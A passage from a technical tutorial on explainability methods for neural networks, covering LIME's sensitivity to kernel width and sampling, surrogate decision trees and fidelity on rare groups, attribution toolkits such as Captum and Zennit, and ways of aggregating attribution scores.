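L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z'))²        π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)
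```

Here f is the model, g is the surrogate and x is the original input. Each copy z has a simplified form z′, a list with a one for each feature it keeps and a zero for each it loses. D is a distance, and the kernel width σ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. The penalty Ω keeps g simple. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K non-zero coefficients. They choose the K features with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit by least squares.

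The small network has only two features, so we can list every copy. Setting a feature to zero switches it off, and a = exp(−1/σ²):

| Features kept | Input | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| x1 only | (1, 0) | −1 | a |
| x2 only | (0, 2) | 4 | a |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | a² |

Least squares gives x1 a coefficient of (1 − a)/(1 + a) and x2 a coefficient of (6 + 4a)/(1 + a). These approach the leave-one-out effects, 1 and 6, as the kernel narrows, and 0 and 5 as it widens. The x1 coefficient approaches 0 because x1 raises the output by 1 when x2 is present and lowers it by 1 when x2 is absent. LIME does not guarantee completeness. At σ = 1, the coefficients are 0.46 and 5.46 and the intercept is −1.07, so the surrogate predicts 4.86 instead of 5.

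Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, and the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class.

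### How the kernel width changes the sign

LIME can also perturb numerical columns without switching them off. According to the LIME documentation's *lime package* page, the software draws new values around the mean of the training data, unless the user asks for samples around the input itself. Suppose the training data for the small network have a mean of (1, 4) and a standard deviation of 1 in each feature. This code explains the output at (1, 2):

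```python
import numpy as np

def f(X):
    h1 = np.maximum(X[:, 0] + X[:, 1], 0)
    h2 = np.maximum(3 * X[:, 0] - X[:, 1], 0)
    return 2 * h1 - h2

def lime(x, width, n=200_000, seed=0):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    X = np.array([1., 4.]) + rng.standard_normal((n, 2))    # perturbed inputs
    w = np.exp(-((X - x) ** 2).sum(axis=1) / width ** 2)    # closeness to x
    A = np.column_stack([np.ones(n), X])
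    r = np.sqrt(w)
    return np.linalg.lstsq(A * r[:, None], f(X) * r, rcond=None)[0][1:]

for width in (0.2, 0.5, 1, 2):
    print(width, lime(np.array([1., 2.]), width))
```

With many samples, the coefficients approach these values:

| Kernel width | Weight beyond the boundary | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | −0.95 | 2.98 |
| 0.5 | 23% | −0.31 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.28 | 2.57 |
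| 2 | 55% | 0.65 | 2.45 |

The network's slopes are (−1, 3) near the input and (2, 2) beyond the line x2 = 3·x1, where the second neuron switches off. The weighted samples follow a normal distribution, so each coefficient equals the network's average slope over them. x1's coefficient turns positive once more than a third of the weight lies beyond the line. The package's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 1.06 here. This width also gives x1 a positive coefficient.

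The same thing happens with real data. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on 80% of 1,000 German credit records and applied LIME to the rest. When they halved the kernel width, 20% of LIME's coefficients changed sign.

The drawback of a narrow kernel is that few samples determine the fit. If we draw 5,000 samples for the small network, their weights add up to about 1,700 at a kernel width of 2 but only about 14 at a width of 0.2. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a trade-off in which widening the kernel makes LIME's explanations more stable but less faithful to the model.

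By default, the package also sorts each numerical column into four bins with equal shares of the data. For each column, the surrogate's only input is whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed that when the explained model is linear and there are many samples, a feature's coefficient is its slope in that model times the difference between the mean of the original's bin and the average of the other bins' means.

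Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and has a value of 1. With four bins, the value falls into the bin from 0 to 5, whose mean is 2.5. The means of the other three bins are −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, which average about −0.83. The difference is about 3.3, so the coefficient is about 3.3 times the slope. With five bins, the value falls into the middle bin, from −2 to 2. Its mean and the average of the other means are both 0, so the coefficient is 0 whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this in an experiment where switching from four bins to five reduced every coefficient to nearly 0.

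They also proved that features the model never uses get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But Amoukou and Brunel point out that LIME can give a nonzero coefficient to a feature that has no influence near the input, because some of the samples come from regions where the feature matters.

### Different results from repeated runs

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method "fairly robust to sampling noise". Later researchers found that this depends on the choice of interpretable features. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME repeatedly on a classifier of scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They measured how well the runs agreed on the ranking of image regions, and how much of the variation in the classifier's outputs the surrogate reproduced (R²):

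| How they divided the page | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Boxes around text, with a 30 × 10 grid for the rest | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Using more regions adds coefficients to estimate, so the explanations need more samples to become stable. How well they fit also matters, and even the fit with the highest R² leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained.

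How the page is divided also determines what LIME can find. Many of these documents carry identification codes that reveal their class, and classifiers learn to use them. When the page was divided into text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 sampled documents. When it was divided into SLIC superpixels, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15 and averaged about 39th in the other 10. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels mixing the small code with the background.

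*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports better stability. Ten LIME runs on each of 100 images had an average concordance of 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. This comparison covered only the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients, whereas Telnoff and colleagues compared the ranks of all regions. Both results could hold if LIME ranks the top regions consistently but not the rest.

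Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes DLIME, which replaces random perturbation with clustering, and US-LIME, which concentrates the samples near the input and the model's decision boundary. *Green LIME* (2025) uses methods from the design of experiments to choose the samples. Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable but hides the variation between seeds. It is more informative to run LIME with several seeds and report the range, along with the R² the package returns.

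A low R² is a useful warning. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) tested LIME on simulated data that included pure noise features. For a prediction near the top of the model's range, R² was only 0.40, and a noise feature had the largest contribution.

### Models built to deceive LIME

Most of LIME's perturbed copies do not resemble real data, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues combined two models with a detector:

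```
output(x) = biased(x)      if x looks like real data
            harmless(x)    if x looks like a perturbed copy
```

In one test, the biased model based its decisions on a person's race, and the harmless model used an unrelated feature. Real people received the biased decisions, but LIME fitted its surrogate mostly to the harmless model's decisions, so race seemed unimportant.

This matters most for an outside auditor who can only query the model. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) proposes a defence that looks for outputs that are anomalous given their inputs. One algorithm detects the attack, and another improves the explanation's fidelity during it. The defence needs a set of realistic samples, which can be expensive to collect, and an attack that alters the model's outputs only occasionally is harder to detect.

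### Growing and pruning a surrogate tree

A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is x1 at most 0.5?", and each answer leads to another question or to a leaf with a prediction. Training a tree to imitate a network takes five steps:

1. Collect inputs and split them into three parts, for fitting, tuning and testing.
2. Run the network on all of them and use its predictions as labels. The true labels play no role in the fit.
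3. Grow the tree. At each leaf, try every feature and threshold, and keep the split that leaves the two new groups most uniform in their labels.
4. Prune the tree by removing splits that add little.
5. Measure fidelity on the test part, as the share of inputs for which the tree and the network agree.

A common method of pruning minimises the tree's error plus α times its number of leaves. Suppose that a tree with 20 leaves disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs and a pruned version with 8 leaves disagrees on 6%. The costs are 0.05 + 20α and 0.06 + 8α, so the smaller tree wins when α is above about 0.0008. The tuning data help choose α. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, where the pruning error is by default an impurity measure, the procedure looks like this:

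```python
from sklearn.tree import DecisionTreeClassifier

# network(X) returns the network's predicted classes
y_fit, y_tune, y_test = network(X_fit), network(X_tune), network(X_test)

path = DecisionTreeClassifier(random_state=0).cost_complexity_pruning_path(X_fit, y_fit)
trees = [DecisionTreeClassifier(random_state=0, ccp_alpha=a).fit(X_fit, y_fit)
         for a in path.ccp_alphas.clip(min=0)]

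best = max(t.score(X_tune, y_tune) for t in trees)
good = [t for t in trees if t.score(X_tune, y_tune) >= best - 0.01]
tree = min(good, key=lambda t: t.get_n_leaves())     # smallest tree within 1 point

print(tree.score(X_test, y_test))                    # fidelity
print(tree.score(X_test, true_test))                 # accuracy
print(tree.score(X_test[rare], y_test[rare]))        # fidelity on a rare group
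```

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces surrogate trees to TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting trees from neural networks. It adds that solvers for optimal trees could also fit surrogates if given the network's outputs instead of the true labels.

Few training examples reach the deeper nodes of a tree, which leaves little data for choosing the next split. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) solves this by generating new inputs that reach the leaf being split and labelling them with the model. On five small datasets, the resulting trees imitated neural networks better than trees from CART, the standard algorithm. The largest gain in classification was on a dataset of skin diseases, where the agreement score rose from 0.964 to 0.997.

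Repeated extractions from the same model can produce different trees, even when fidelity is high. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk and compared them node by node. On average, 52% of the nodes matched with 2,000 generated inputs per split, and 67% did with 20,000. For an older method that also generates inputs, the shares were 22% and 25%. A particular split therefore means little unless it reappears when the tree is refitted.

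### Fidelity, accuracy and rare groups

A tree can match the network closely (high fidelity) and still predict the true outcome poorly (low accuracy). If a network with two classes is 90% accurate and the tree agrees with it on 95% of inputs, the tree's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%. The diabetes risk model scored only 0.24 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy, so a tree that matched it perfectly would also have predicted diabetes poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates with high fidelity that predicted the real outcome worse than simple linear models trained on the data.

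For explaining the network, low accuracy is not a defect, because a good surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes. A more serious problem is that average fidelity can hide a failure on a small group. Suppose a hospital tests a surrogate tree on 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a rare condition:

| Patients | Number | Tree agrees with network | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the condition | 9,800 | 9,702 | 99% |
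| With the condition | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,782 | 97.8% |

Pruning makes such failures more likely. Even if one extra split corrected all 120 disagreements in the rare group, it would raise overall fidelity by only 1.2 points, and pruning with an α above 0.012 would remove that split. The remedy is to measure fidelity separately for each group that matters, with enough cases for a precise estimate. For example, if the tree agrees with the network on 18 of 20 patients, the 95% confidence interval for fidelity is about 68% to 99%.

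Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested local and global surrogates for gaps in fidelity between groups, using data on income, law students, intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% lower than the average. Training the surrogates to balance the groups reduced the gaps but did not close them.

These gaps can make a network look fairer than it is. Suppose a network approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 40% from another. A tree that matches the first rate but approves 50% of the second group shows a disparity of 10 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the two disparities differ by exactly the difference between the tree's average errors on the two groups.

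*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) notes that practical methods of tree extraction do not guarantee fidelity. It uses the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning to provide a guarantee, which limits how often the tree is likely to disagree with the model. But this limit applies only to the overall rate, so the disagreements could all fall in one group.

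### Why pixels and tokens make poor splits

An ordinary tree splits on one feature at a time, but networks combine many. Suppose two features range evenly from 0 to 1 and the network predicts class 1 whenever they sum to more than 1. A linear surrogate would need only two coefficients to represent this diagonal boundary, while a tree can only approximate it with a staircase. A tree with two leaves agrees with the network on 75% of inputs, one with ten leaves on 95%, and one with 50 leaves on 99%.

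This problem is much worse for images. A tree with 16 leaves has 15 splits, so it can use at most 15 of the 50,176 pixels in a VGG-16 input image. A single pixel gives almost no information about the object, and shifting the image slightly changes which pixels are dark.

Text has a similar problem. If the features are token positions, one extra word at the start shifts all the others. If they record only which words are present, "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same features, so the tree must give them the same label. The numbers in a word's embedding avoid both problems, but a reader can't interpret a threshold on one of them.

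More complex networks are harder for trees to approximate, even when the features are meaningful. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested three kinds of surrogate within LIME on five datasets. As the network grew more complex, linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest, and ordinary trees also lost fidelity. Trees with soft splits, which blend both branches instead of choosing one, kept a high R².

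Surrogate trees therefore work best on tables with a modest number of meaningful columns. For images and text, a user can describe each input by attributes that people recognise, such as the length of a review or whether a photograph contains a ruler. The tree then shows how the predictions vary with those attributes, but it cannot reveal a dependence on anything the user left out.

### What the four methods require

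| Method | Access to the model | Scope | Typical cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | gradients | one prediction | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | a signed score for every feature |
| LRP | weights and activations of every layer | one prediction | one forward and one backward pass | a score for every feature and neuron |
| LIME | outputs only | one prediction | 1,000 forward passes for images, 5,000 for tables | coefficients for a few words, regions or bins |
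| Surrogate tree | outputs only | a whole dataset | one forward pass per example | a flow chart of rules |

The forward-pass counts for LIME come from the package's default settings. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) gives the usual range as 1,000 to 10,000 perturbed copies per input, and uses 50 steps for IG. A surrogate tree also needs many forward passes to label examples, but only once. Labelling 10,000 examples takes as many passes as two LIME explanations of a table row.

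LIME's advantages are that it works on any model, including one available only through a company's API, and that its features can be larger than single pixels. Speed is little reason to prefer it for anyone with full access to the network. Of the four methods, only the surrogate tree describes many predictions at once without a further step, such as averaging attributions over many inputs.

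## Choosing a toolkit and knowing what it computes

Skater was an early attempt to put LRP, IG, LIME and surrogate trees into one Python library. The package page, *Skater*, lists Aaron Kramer, Pramit Choudhary and an internal team at DataScience.com as the library's developers. *Interpreting predictive models with Skater* (Choudhary, 2018) explains why they wrote it. The company considered buying a model to judge the sentiment of consumer reviews, but the team did not know which one to trust. They also found no mature open-source library that could explain both single predictions and a model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

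Choudhary later used Skater to compare two commercial sentiment models on a review of the television series *House of Cards*. Both rated the review positive, but LIME showed that the model that gave the higher probability relied on words such as "is", "that" and "of", so Choudhary suggested that a buyer might prefer the other one. Skater could compare them because it wraps each model, whether in memory or behind a web address, in an object that only has to return predictions.

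The same wrapper works for Skater's surrogate trees, feature importance scores and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Skater can also fit rule lists, which are ordered if–then rules. LRP and IG need access to the network itself, so Skater offers them only for TensorFlow and Keras models, with code adapted from Marco Ancona's DeepExplain library.

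Skater's LRP has only the ε rule. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with a small ε, this rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. Agreement between the two methods in such a network is therefore no evidence that either is right.

Oracle bought DataScience.com in 2018, and Skater's code moved to Oracle's GitHub account. A copy of the repository from May 2022, Oracle's *Skater*, still describes the project as a beta. Its developers uploaded the latest release, 1.1.2, with Python 2.7, which lost official support in January 2020. In 2024, the package index entry Ecosyste.ms' *skater* listed that release as over five years old and counted 422 downloads in a month. The release also predates TensorFlow 2, and the instructions for installing the rule lists rely on an option that Python's package installer, pip, removed in 2023. Skater may still be useful for reproducing old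 results, but new projects need a different toolkit.

### Toolkits in current use

None of the current toolkits in the table below has all four methods. Captum, the general-purpose library for PyTorch, lacks only surrogate trees. Version 0.9.0 came out on 17 April 2026, according to piwheels' *captum*, and needs at least Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3. Zennit, by Christopher Anders and colleagues, is also for PyTorch but focuses on LRP. Its latest version, 1.0.0, dates from 2025.

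For TensorFlow and Keras, iNNvestigate offers LRP, while Seldon's Alibi offers IG. Xplique offers IG and LIME for TensorFlow and also accepts PyTorch models. Interpreto explains language models from the Hugging Face library. IBM's AIX360 is a broad collection of methods, most of them for tabular data. For R, the innsight package, which Koenen and Wright described, offers LRP, IG and LIME.

| Toolkit | Framework | LRP rules | IG | LIME | Surrogate trees | Tests of attributions |
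|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | PyTorch | ε, γ, positive-only | yes, five ways of placing the points | yes | no | infidelity, sensitivity |
| Zennit | PyTorch | ε, γ, αβ, pixel, squared weights, flat | yes | no | no | no |
| iNNvestigate | TensorFlow/Keras | basic, ε, αβ, pixel, squared weights, flat | yes | no | no | no |
| Alibi | TensorFlow/Keras for IG | none | yes, five ways of placing the points | no | no | no |
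| AIX360 | mixed | none | for time series | yes | for comparing two models | faithfulness, monotonicity |
| Xplique | TensorFlow, PyTorch | none | yes | yes | no | deletion, insertion, stability |
| Interpreto | Hugging Face | none | yes | yes | no | deletion, insertion |
| innsight | R | basic, ε, αβ | yes | yes | no | no |

The flat rule ignores the weights and divides a neuron's relevance evenly among its inputs. For surrogate trees, scikit-learn is enough.

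IG works with almost any network that has gradients. Its main practical problem is memory, because Captum by default processes all the steps for all the inputs in a single batch. Ten images with 50 steps make a batch of 500. The `internal_batch_size` option splits this into smaller batches without changing the result.

LRP depends more on how the network is written. Zennit changes the backward pass of PyTorch modules, the objects that represent layers, so it cannot apply a rule to an operation that is not a module. If a GELU activation is an ordinary function call, for example, relevance gets multiplied by the GELU's slope instead of passing through unchanged. Worse, a skip connection written with a plus sign doubles the total relevance, because the gradient of a sum is 1 for both terms and each branch therefore receives the full amount. Zennit includes tools that temporarily rewrite common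 models, such as ResNets, to avoid this.

Since version 0.6.0, Captum's LRP has raised an error if the model uses the same module twice, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*. Many people define one ReLU and call it after every layer, so they have to give each layer its own ReLU before LRP will run. Some layer types also have no default rule. One user reported on GitHub that Captum's LRP rejected the three-dimensional convolutions in a video classifier. Adding the layer type to Captum's internal list made the code run, but the user was not sure that the result meant anything.

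For a PyTorch image classifier, Captum is the simpler choice for IG, and Zennit is better for LRP because it has more rules and ready-made combinations of them. Neither includes the attention rules that LRP needs for transformers, but LXT, a library by Achtibat and colleagues, does.

### A test for a new installation

The small network from the earlier sections makes a good test, because its correct scores are known. The following code builds it in PyTorch and runs both of Captum's methods at the input (1, 2):

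```python
import torch
from torch import nn
from captum.attr import IntegratedGradients, LRP
from captum.attr._utils.lrp_rules import GammaRule

model = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(2, 2, bias=False), nn.ReLU(),
                      nn.Linear(2, 1, bias=False))
with torch.no_grad():
    model[0].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [3., -1.]]))
    model[2].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[2., -1.]]))
x = torch.tensor([[1., 2.]])

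ig = IntegratedGradients(model)
print(ig.attribute(x, target=0))                  # [-1, 6]

scores, delta = ig.attribute(x, baselines=torch.tensor([[0., 3.]]),
                             target=0, return_convergence_delta=True)
print(scores, delta)                              # about [1.22, -2.26] and -0.045

print(LRP(model).attribute(x, target=0))          # [-1, 6]

model[0].rule = GammaRule(gamma=0.25)
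model[2].rule = GammaRule(gamma=0.25)
print(LRP(model).attribute(x, target=0))          # [0.2747, 4.7253]
```

The scores (−1, 6) alone are a weak test of which method ran, because IG with a zero baseline, LRP with a tiny ε and gradient × input all return them on this network. The other two results can show that the wrong method ran.

With the baseline (0, 3), the exact IG scores are 1.25 and −2.25. Captum's scores are slightly off with its default of 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre quadrature. This rule places and weights the points to integrate smooth functions very accurately, but the gradient here jumps three quarters of the way along the path, where the second neuron switches on. The convergence delta, the sum of the scores minus the true change in output, shows the error and shrinks to about −0.0045 with `n_steps=500`.

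Zennit needs a rule for each type of layer and a starting relevance for the output:

```python
from zennit.attribution import Gradient
from zennit.composites import LayerMapComposite
from zennit.rules import Epsilon, Gamma, Pass

def lrp(rule, start):
    composite = LayerMapComposite([(nn.ReLU, Pass()), (nn.Linear, rule)])
    with Gradient(model, composite) as attributor:
        output, relevance = attributor(x, start)
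    return relevance

y = model(x).detach()                             # 5
print(lrp(Epsilon(), torch.ones(1, 1)))           # [-0.2, 1.2]
print(lrp(Epsilon(), y))                          # [-1, 6]
print(lrp(Gamma(0.25), y))                        # [0.2747, 4.7253]
```

Real networks have biases, so it is worth repeating the test with one. The line `model[0].bias = nn.Parameter(torch.tensor([-1., 0.]))` gives the first neuron a bias of −1 and lowers the output to 3. The toolkits should then return these scores:

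| Method and settings | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, IG with default settings | −1.69 | 4.61 | 2.92 |
| Captum, LRP with default rules | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Zennit, `Epsilon()`, starting from the output | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Zennit, `Epsilon()`, starting from 1 | −0.33 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Zennit, `Epsilon(zero_params=['bias'])`, starting from the output | −1.67 | 4.67 | 3 |

Four of these five rows use LRP with the ε rule or its equivalent on the same network and input, yet they contain three different pairs of scores, all correct for their settings.

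### Why the same method gives different numbers

Part of the difference in the table comes from the starting relevance. The examples in Zennit's *Getting started* pass back a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for the others, so the scores are shares of the output. Confident and uncertain predictions therefore start with the same relevance, which matters when comparing or averaging across images but does not affect a single heatmap. DetoxAI, a library that uses Zennit, uses the output itself as the starting relevance.

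Captum's documentation contradicts itself about whether the scores sum to 1 or to the output. Captum's *LRP* states that they sum to 1 and that users must multiply them by the output to compare them with other software. The same page defines the convergence delta as the difference between the sum of the scores and the output, and says it should be zero. The source code of Captum's layer-by-layer version also says the scores sum to 1, but it multiplies them by the output before returning them. Someone who followed the documentation would therefore multiply twice and, on the small network without biases, get (−5, 30) instead of (−1, 6).

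Toolkits explain whatever number the model returns, which can be a logit or a probability. Keras classifiers often end with a softmax and so return probabilities, while PyTorch classifiers usually return logits. Xplique explains the last layer by default, but the recommended choice is the layer before the softmax. In Alibi, the `target_fn` setting selects the number to explain, according to Seldon's documentation.

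If the small network's output of 5 is the logit for one of two classes and the other class's logit is 0, the first class has a probability of 0.993. IG with a zero baseline gives (−1, 6) for the logit and (−0.099, 0.592) for the probability, which rises from 0.5 at the baseline. The ratio between the two features' attributions stays the same here, though in a network with more classes it usually would not. Gradient × input changes much more, to (−0.007, 0.040) for the probability, because the softmax is nearly flat when one class's probability is close to 1.

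Biases explain the rest of the table. By default, the ε rule in Captum and Zennit assigns each bias a share of the relevance, and that share never reaches the input. The formulas in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, for the Julia language, do the same, and the documentation of innsight's *LRP* gives this as the reason the scores only approximately sum to the output. In the table, Captum's LRP scores exceed the output by 2. This gap comes from the biases, not numerical error, so a smaller ε will not remove it. Zennit's `zero_params` setting leaves the biases out. Zennit's first example keeps them, but its VGG-16 script does not.

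An iNNvestigate user, Shreyas911, took such a gap for a bug in *Relevances not conserved in A1B0, W2, Bounded*. Shreyas911 reproduced the library's positive-only rule by hand and found that it counts a positive bias once in the denominator but gives the inputs no credit for it. If two inputs contribute 1 and 2 and the bias is 1, the inputs get 1/4 and 2/4 of the relevance, and the last quarter is lost. Shreyas911 expected the denominator to include the bias once per input. That would conserve relevance if each input were also credited with one bias, giving shares of 2/5 and 3/5. Leaving the bias out gives 1/3 and 2/3. The library's choice is a legitimate convention, but someone who expects conservation needs to know about it. In this user's test, the version of the rule that ignores biases came closer to conserving relevance, but the remaining gap was larger than rounding error, so the bias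 doesn't explain all of it.

Two toolkits can also use the same name for different formulas. The published positive-only rule keeps every positive contribution, including the product of a negative input and a negative weight. A user reported on GitHub that Captum's version removes the negative weights instead. For the inputs (1, −2) and weights (1, −1), the contributions are 1 and 2, so the published rule gives the inputs 1/3 and 2/3 of the relevance. Captum's version gives all of it to the first input. The two versions agree after a ReLU, because no activation is negative there. They differ in the first layer of most image classifiers, because subtracting the average colour makes dark pixels negative.

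The toolkits also differ in their defaults. Zennit's αβ rule uses α = 2 and β = 1 unless the user changes them. (According to its documentation, the two must sum to one, which fits the sign convention of Bach and colleagues but not these defaults.) In innsight, the default α is 0.5 and β is 1 − α, so half of a neuron's relevance goes to the inputs that raised its value and half, with the same sign, to the inputs that lowered it. A user who switches from Zennit to innsight without setting α will therefore see some features change sign.

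The value of ε also differs, at 0.000001 in Zennit and 0.01 in innsight, according to innsight's source code, *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*. On the small network, innsight's value changes the scores only slightly, from (−1, 6) to (−0.97, 5.95). But if a neuron's contributions sum to only 0.01, it loses half its relevance with innsight's ε and about 0.01% with Zennit's. In a deep network with many such neurons, the larger value gives a less noisy heatmap.

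The pixel rule needs the lowest and highest possible pixel values after preprocessing. Zennit's examples use rough values of −3 and 3, but with the usual ImageNet preprocessing, the red channel runs from about −2.12 to 2.25. A range that is too wide adds to every pixel's share and makes the heatmap more even. Zennit accepts separate limits for each colour channel.

Batch normalisation also affects LRP, as the earlier example with a reversed sign showed. Zennit's canonizers can merge these layers into their neighbours, but only if the user requests it. The canonizer for sequential networks works correctly only if the modules are in the order the network uses them. Captum applies its rules to the layers as they stand, so users have to merge them first, for example with PyTorch's `fuse_conv_bn_eval` function. LRP heatmaps from the two toolkits are comparable only if both use the merged network.

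IG has fewer settings than LRP, and its implementations agree more closely. Captum, Alibi and Xplique use 50 steps by default, and Captum and Alibi both use Gauss–Legendre quadrature. PnP-XAI, from the OpenXAI Project, defaults to 20 steps. The default baseline is usually zero, and two toolkits that share it will agree even when zero is a poor choice for the data.

### How plots change the picture

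Even identical scores can produce different heatmaps. Zennit's example script has three ways of scaling them, which treat the scores (−1, 6) as follows:

| Scaling | x1 | x2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| symmetric | −0.17 | 1 | keeps the sign, with zero in the middle of the colour scale |
| absolute | 0.17 | 1 | hides the sign |
| unaligned | 0 | 1 | gives the lowest score the lowest colour, whatever its sign |

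Captum's function for image heatmaps, `visualize_image_attr`, shows absolute values by default and cuts off the most extreme scores so that a few pixels don't dominate. Unless the user sets `sign="all"`, the plot doesn't show whether a pixel is evidence for or against the class.

The order of operations matters too. Zennit's example adds up the three colour channels before scaling, so a pixel with channel scores of 4, −3 and −1 sums to 0 and looks irrelevant. Taking absolute values first would give it a score of 8 and make it stand out.

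Most plots are also scaled to their own largest score, so a pixel with a score of 0.01 in one image can be as red as a pixel with a score of 10 in another. To compare images, the user has to fix one colour range for all of them. To compare toolkits, it is safer to save the unscaled scores and look at the numbers, starting with their sum.

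## From single predictions to a description of the whole model

Describing a whole model with LRP or IG requires explaining many predictions and combining the results, which can go wrong. In the small network, for example, IG with a zero baseline and LRP with the basic rule both give the scores (−1, 6) at the input (1, 2) and (2, 8) at (1, 4). Feature x1 has the same value in both inputs, but its score is negative in the first and positive in the second.

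### Averaging the scores

The simplest summary is an average over N inputs, with or without the signs:

```
signed mean:          (1/N) · Σ_n R_(i,n)
mean absolute value:  (1/N) · Σ_n |R_(i,n)|
```

Here R_(i,n) is the score of feature i for input n. For the two inputs above, the summaries are:

| Summary | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.5 | 7 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.5 | 7 |
| Range (highest score minus lowest) | 3 | 2 |

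The signed mean makes it look as if x1 always raises the output a little, and the mean absolute value doesn't show direction. Neither shows on its own that x1's scores change sign, but comparing them does, because they would be equal in size if all the scores had the same sign. Ranking by range even puts x1 above x2.

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both kinds of average to choose which parts of a time series to keep. Averaging first and then dropping the sign gives a low rank to features whose scores change sign across samples, while averaging the absolute values finds the most active features, whatever their direction. With time series, positive and negative scores can also cancel within a single prediction. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) adds up each feature's scores over all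 time steps before averaging over the samples, and lets the user choose signed or absolute values. A feature with scores of 3 and −3 at two time steps gets 0 with signed values and 6 with absolute values.

Most people use the mean absolute value. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) interviewed ten developers, all of whom used rankings of this kind somewhere in their work. The paper then compared the mean absolute value with three other statistics on two models. One model uses US census data (the Adult dataset) to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and the other uses a health survey (NHANES) to predict a person's risk of death. The scores came from SHAP, a method based on the same averaging over orders as Shapley–Shubik, but the statistics work equally well for LRP and IG.

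| Statistic | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | average size of the score | capital gain ranks 3rd and capital loss 8th for income |
| Range | highest score minus lowest | capital loss ranks 2nd |
| Typical range | 95th percentile minus 5th | white blood cell count ranks high for risk of death, but red blood cell count does not, although both have a large range |
| Frequency in the top three | share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest scores | 20% for capital gain, 34% for hours worked per week |

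Capital loss rises to second place because a few people in the data have extremely high losses. Capital gain has a larger mean absolute value than hours worked (0.73 against 0.43) but is among the top three features for fewer people. Someone who saw only the usual ranking might conclude that capital gain matters for everyone.

In a second interview, seven of the developers saw the usual ranking first and then all four. Five looked for features whose rank changed and treated these as leads. One found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly realistic and suggested errors in the data. The participants also became less sure of what the model had learned, and some doubted they would have time for four rankings in their own work. Everyone saw the rankings in the same order, so part of their added uncertainty about the model may have come from taking a second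 look.

*φ-Table* (2025) notes that SHAP summaries still usually rank features by the size of their scores, without reporting direction, uncertainty or stability.

### Pooling over groups

Signed scores have an advantage that absolute values lack. If the attributions for each input sum to its output, the attributions for many inputs sum to the total of their outputs. Samek and colleagues use this to pool relevance over any group of features I and any group of inputs G:

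```
R_(I,G) = Σ_(n in G) Σ_(i in I) R_(i,n)
```

The pooled scores for the small network's two inputs are 1 for x1 and 14 for x2. They sum to 15, the total of the outputs 5 and 10. Pooling absolute values instead would give a sum of 17, which doesn't correspond to any output of the network.

Samek and colleagues pooled the scores of their concrete-strength model over three clusters of samples and two groups of features, age and composition. Most of the pooled scores were negative, especially for age. In one cluster, however, composition contributed to high strength, which a single average over all the samples would have hidden.

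Pooling makes sense only if all the scores explain the same output and use the same baseline. The pooled scores also depend on the starting relevance. If LRP starts from 1 instead of the output value, inputs with large outputs no longer dominate the total, and the scores for the small network become (−0.2, 1.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The pooled score of x1 is then 0, although x1 affects both predictions.

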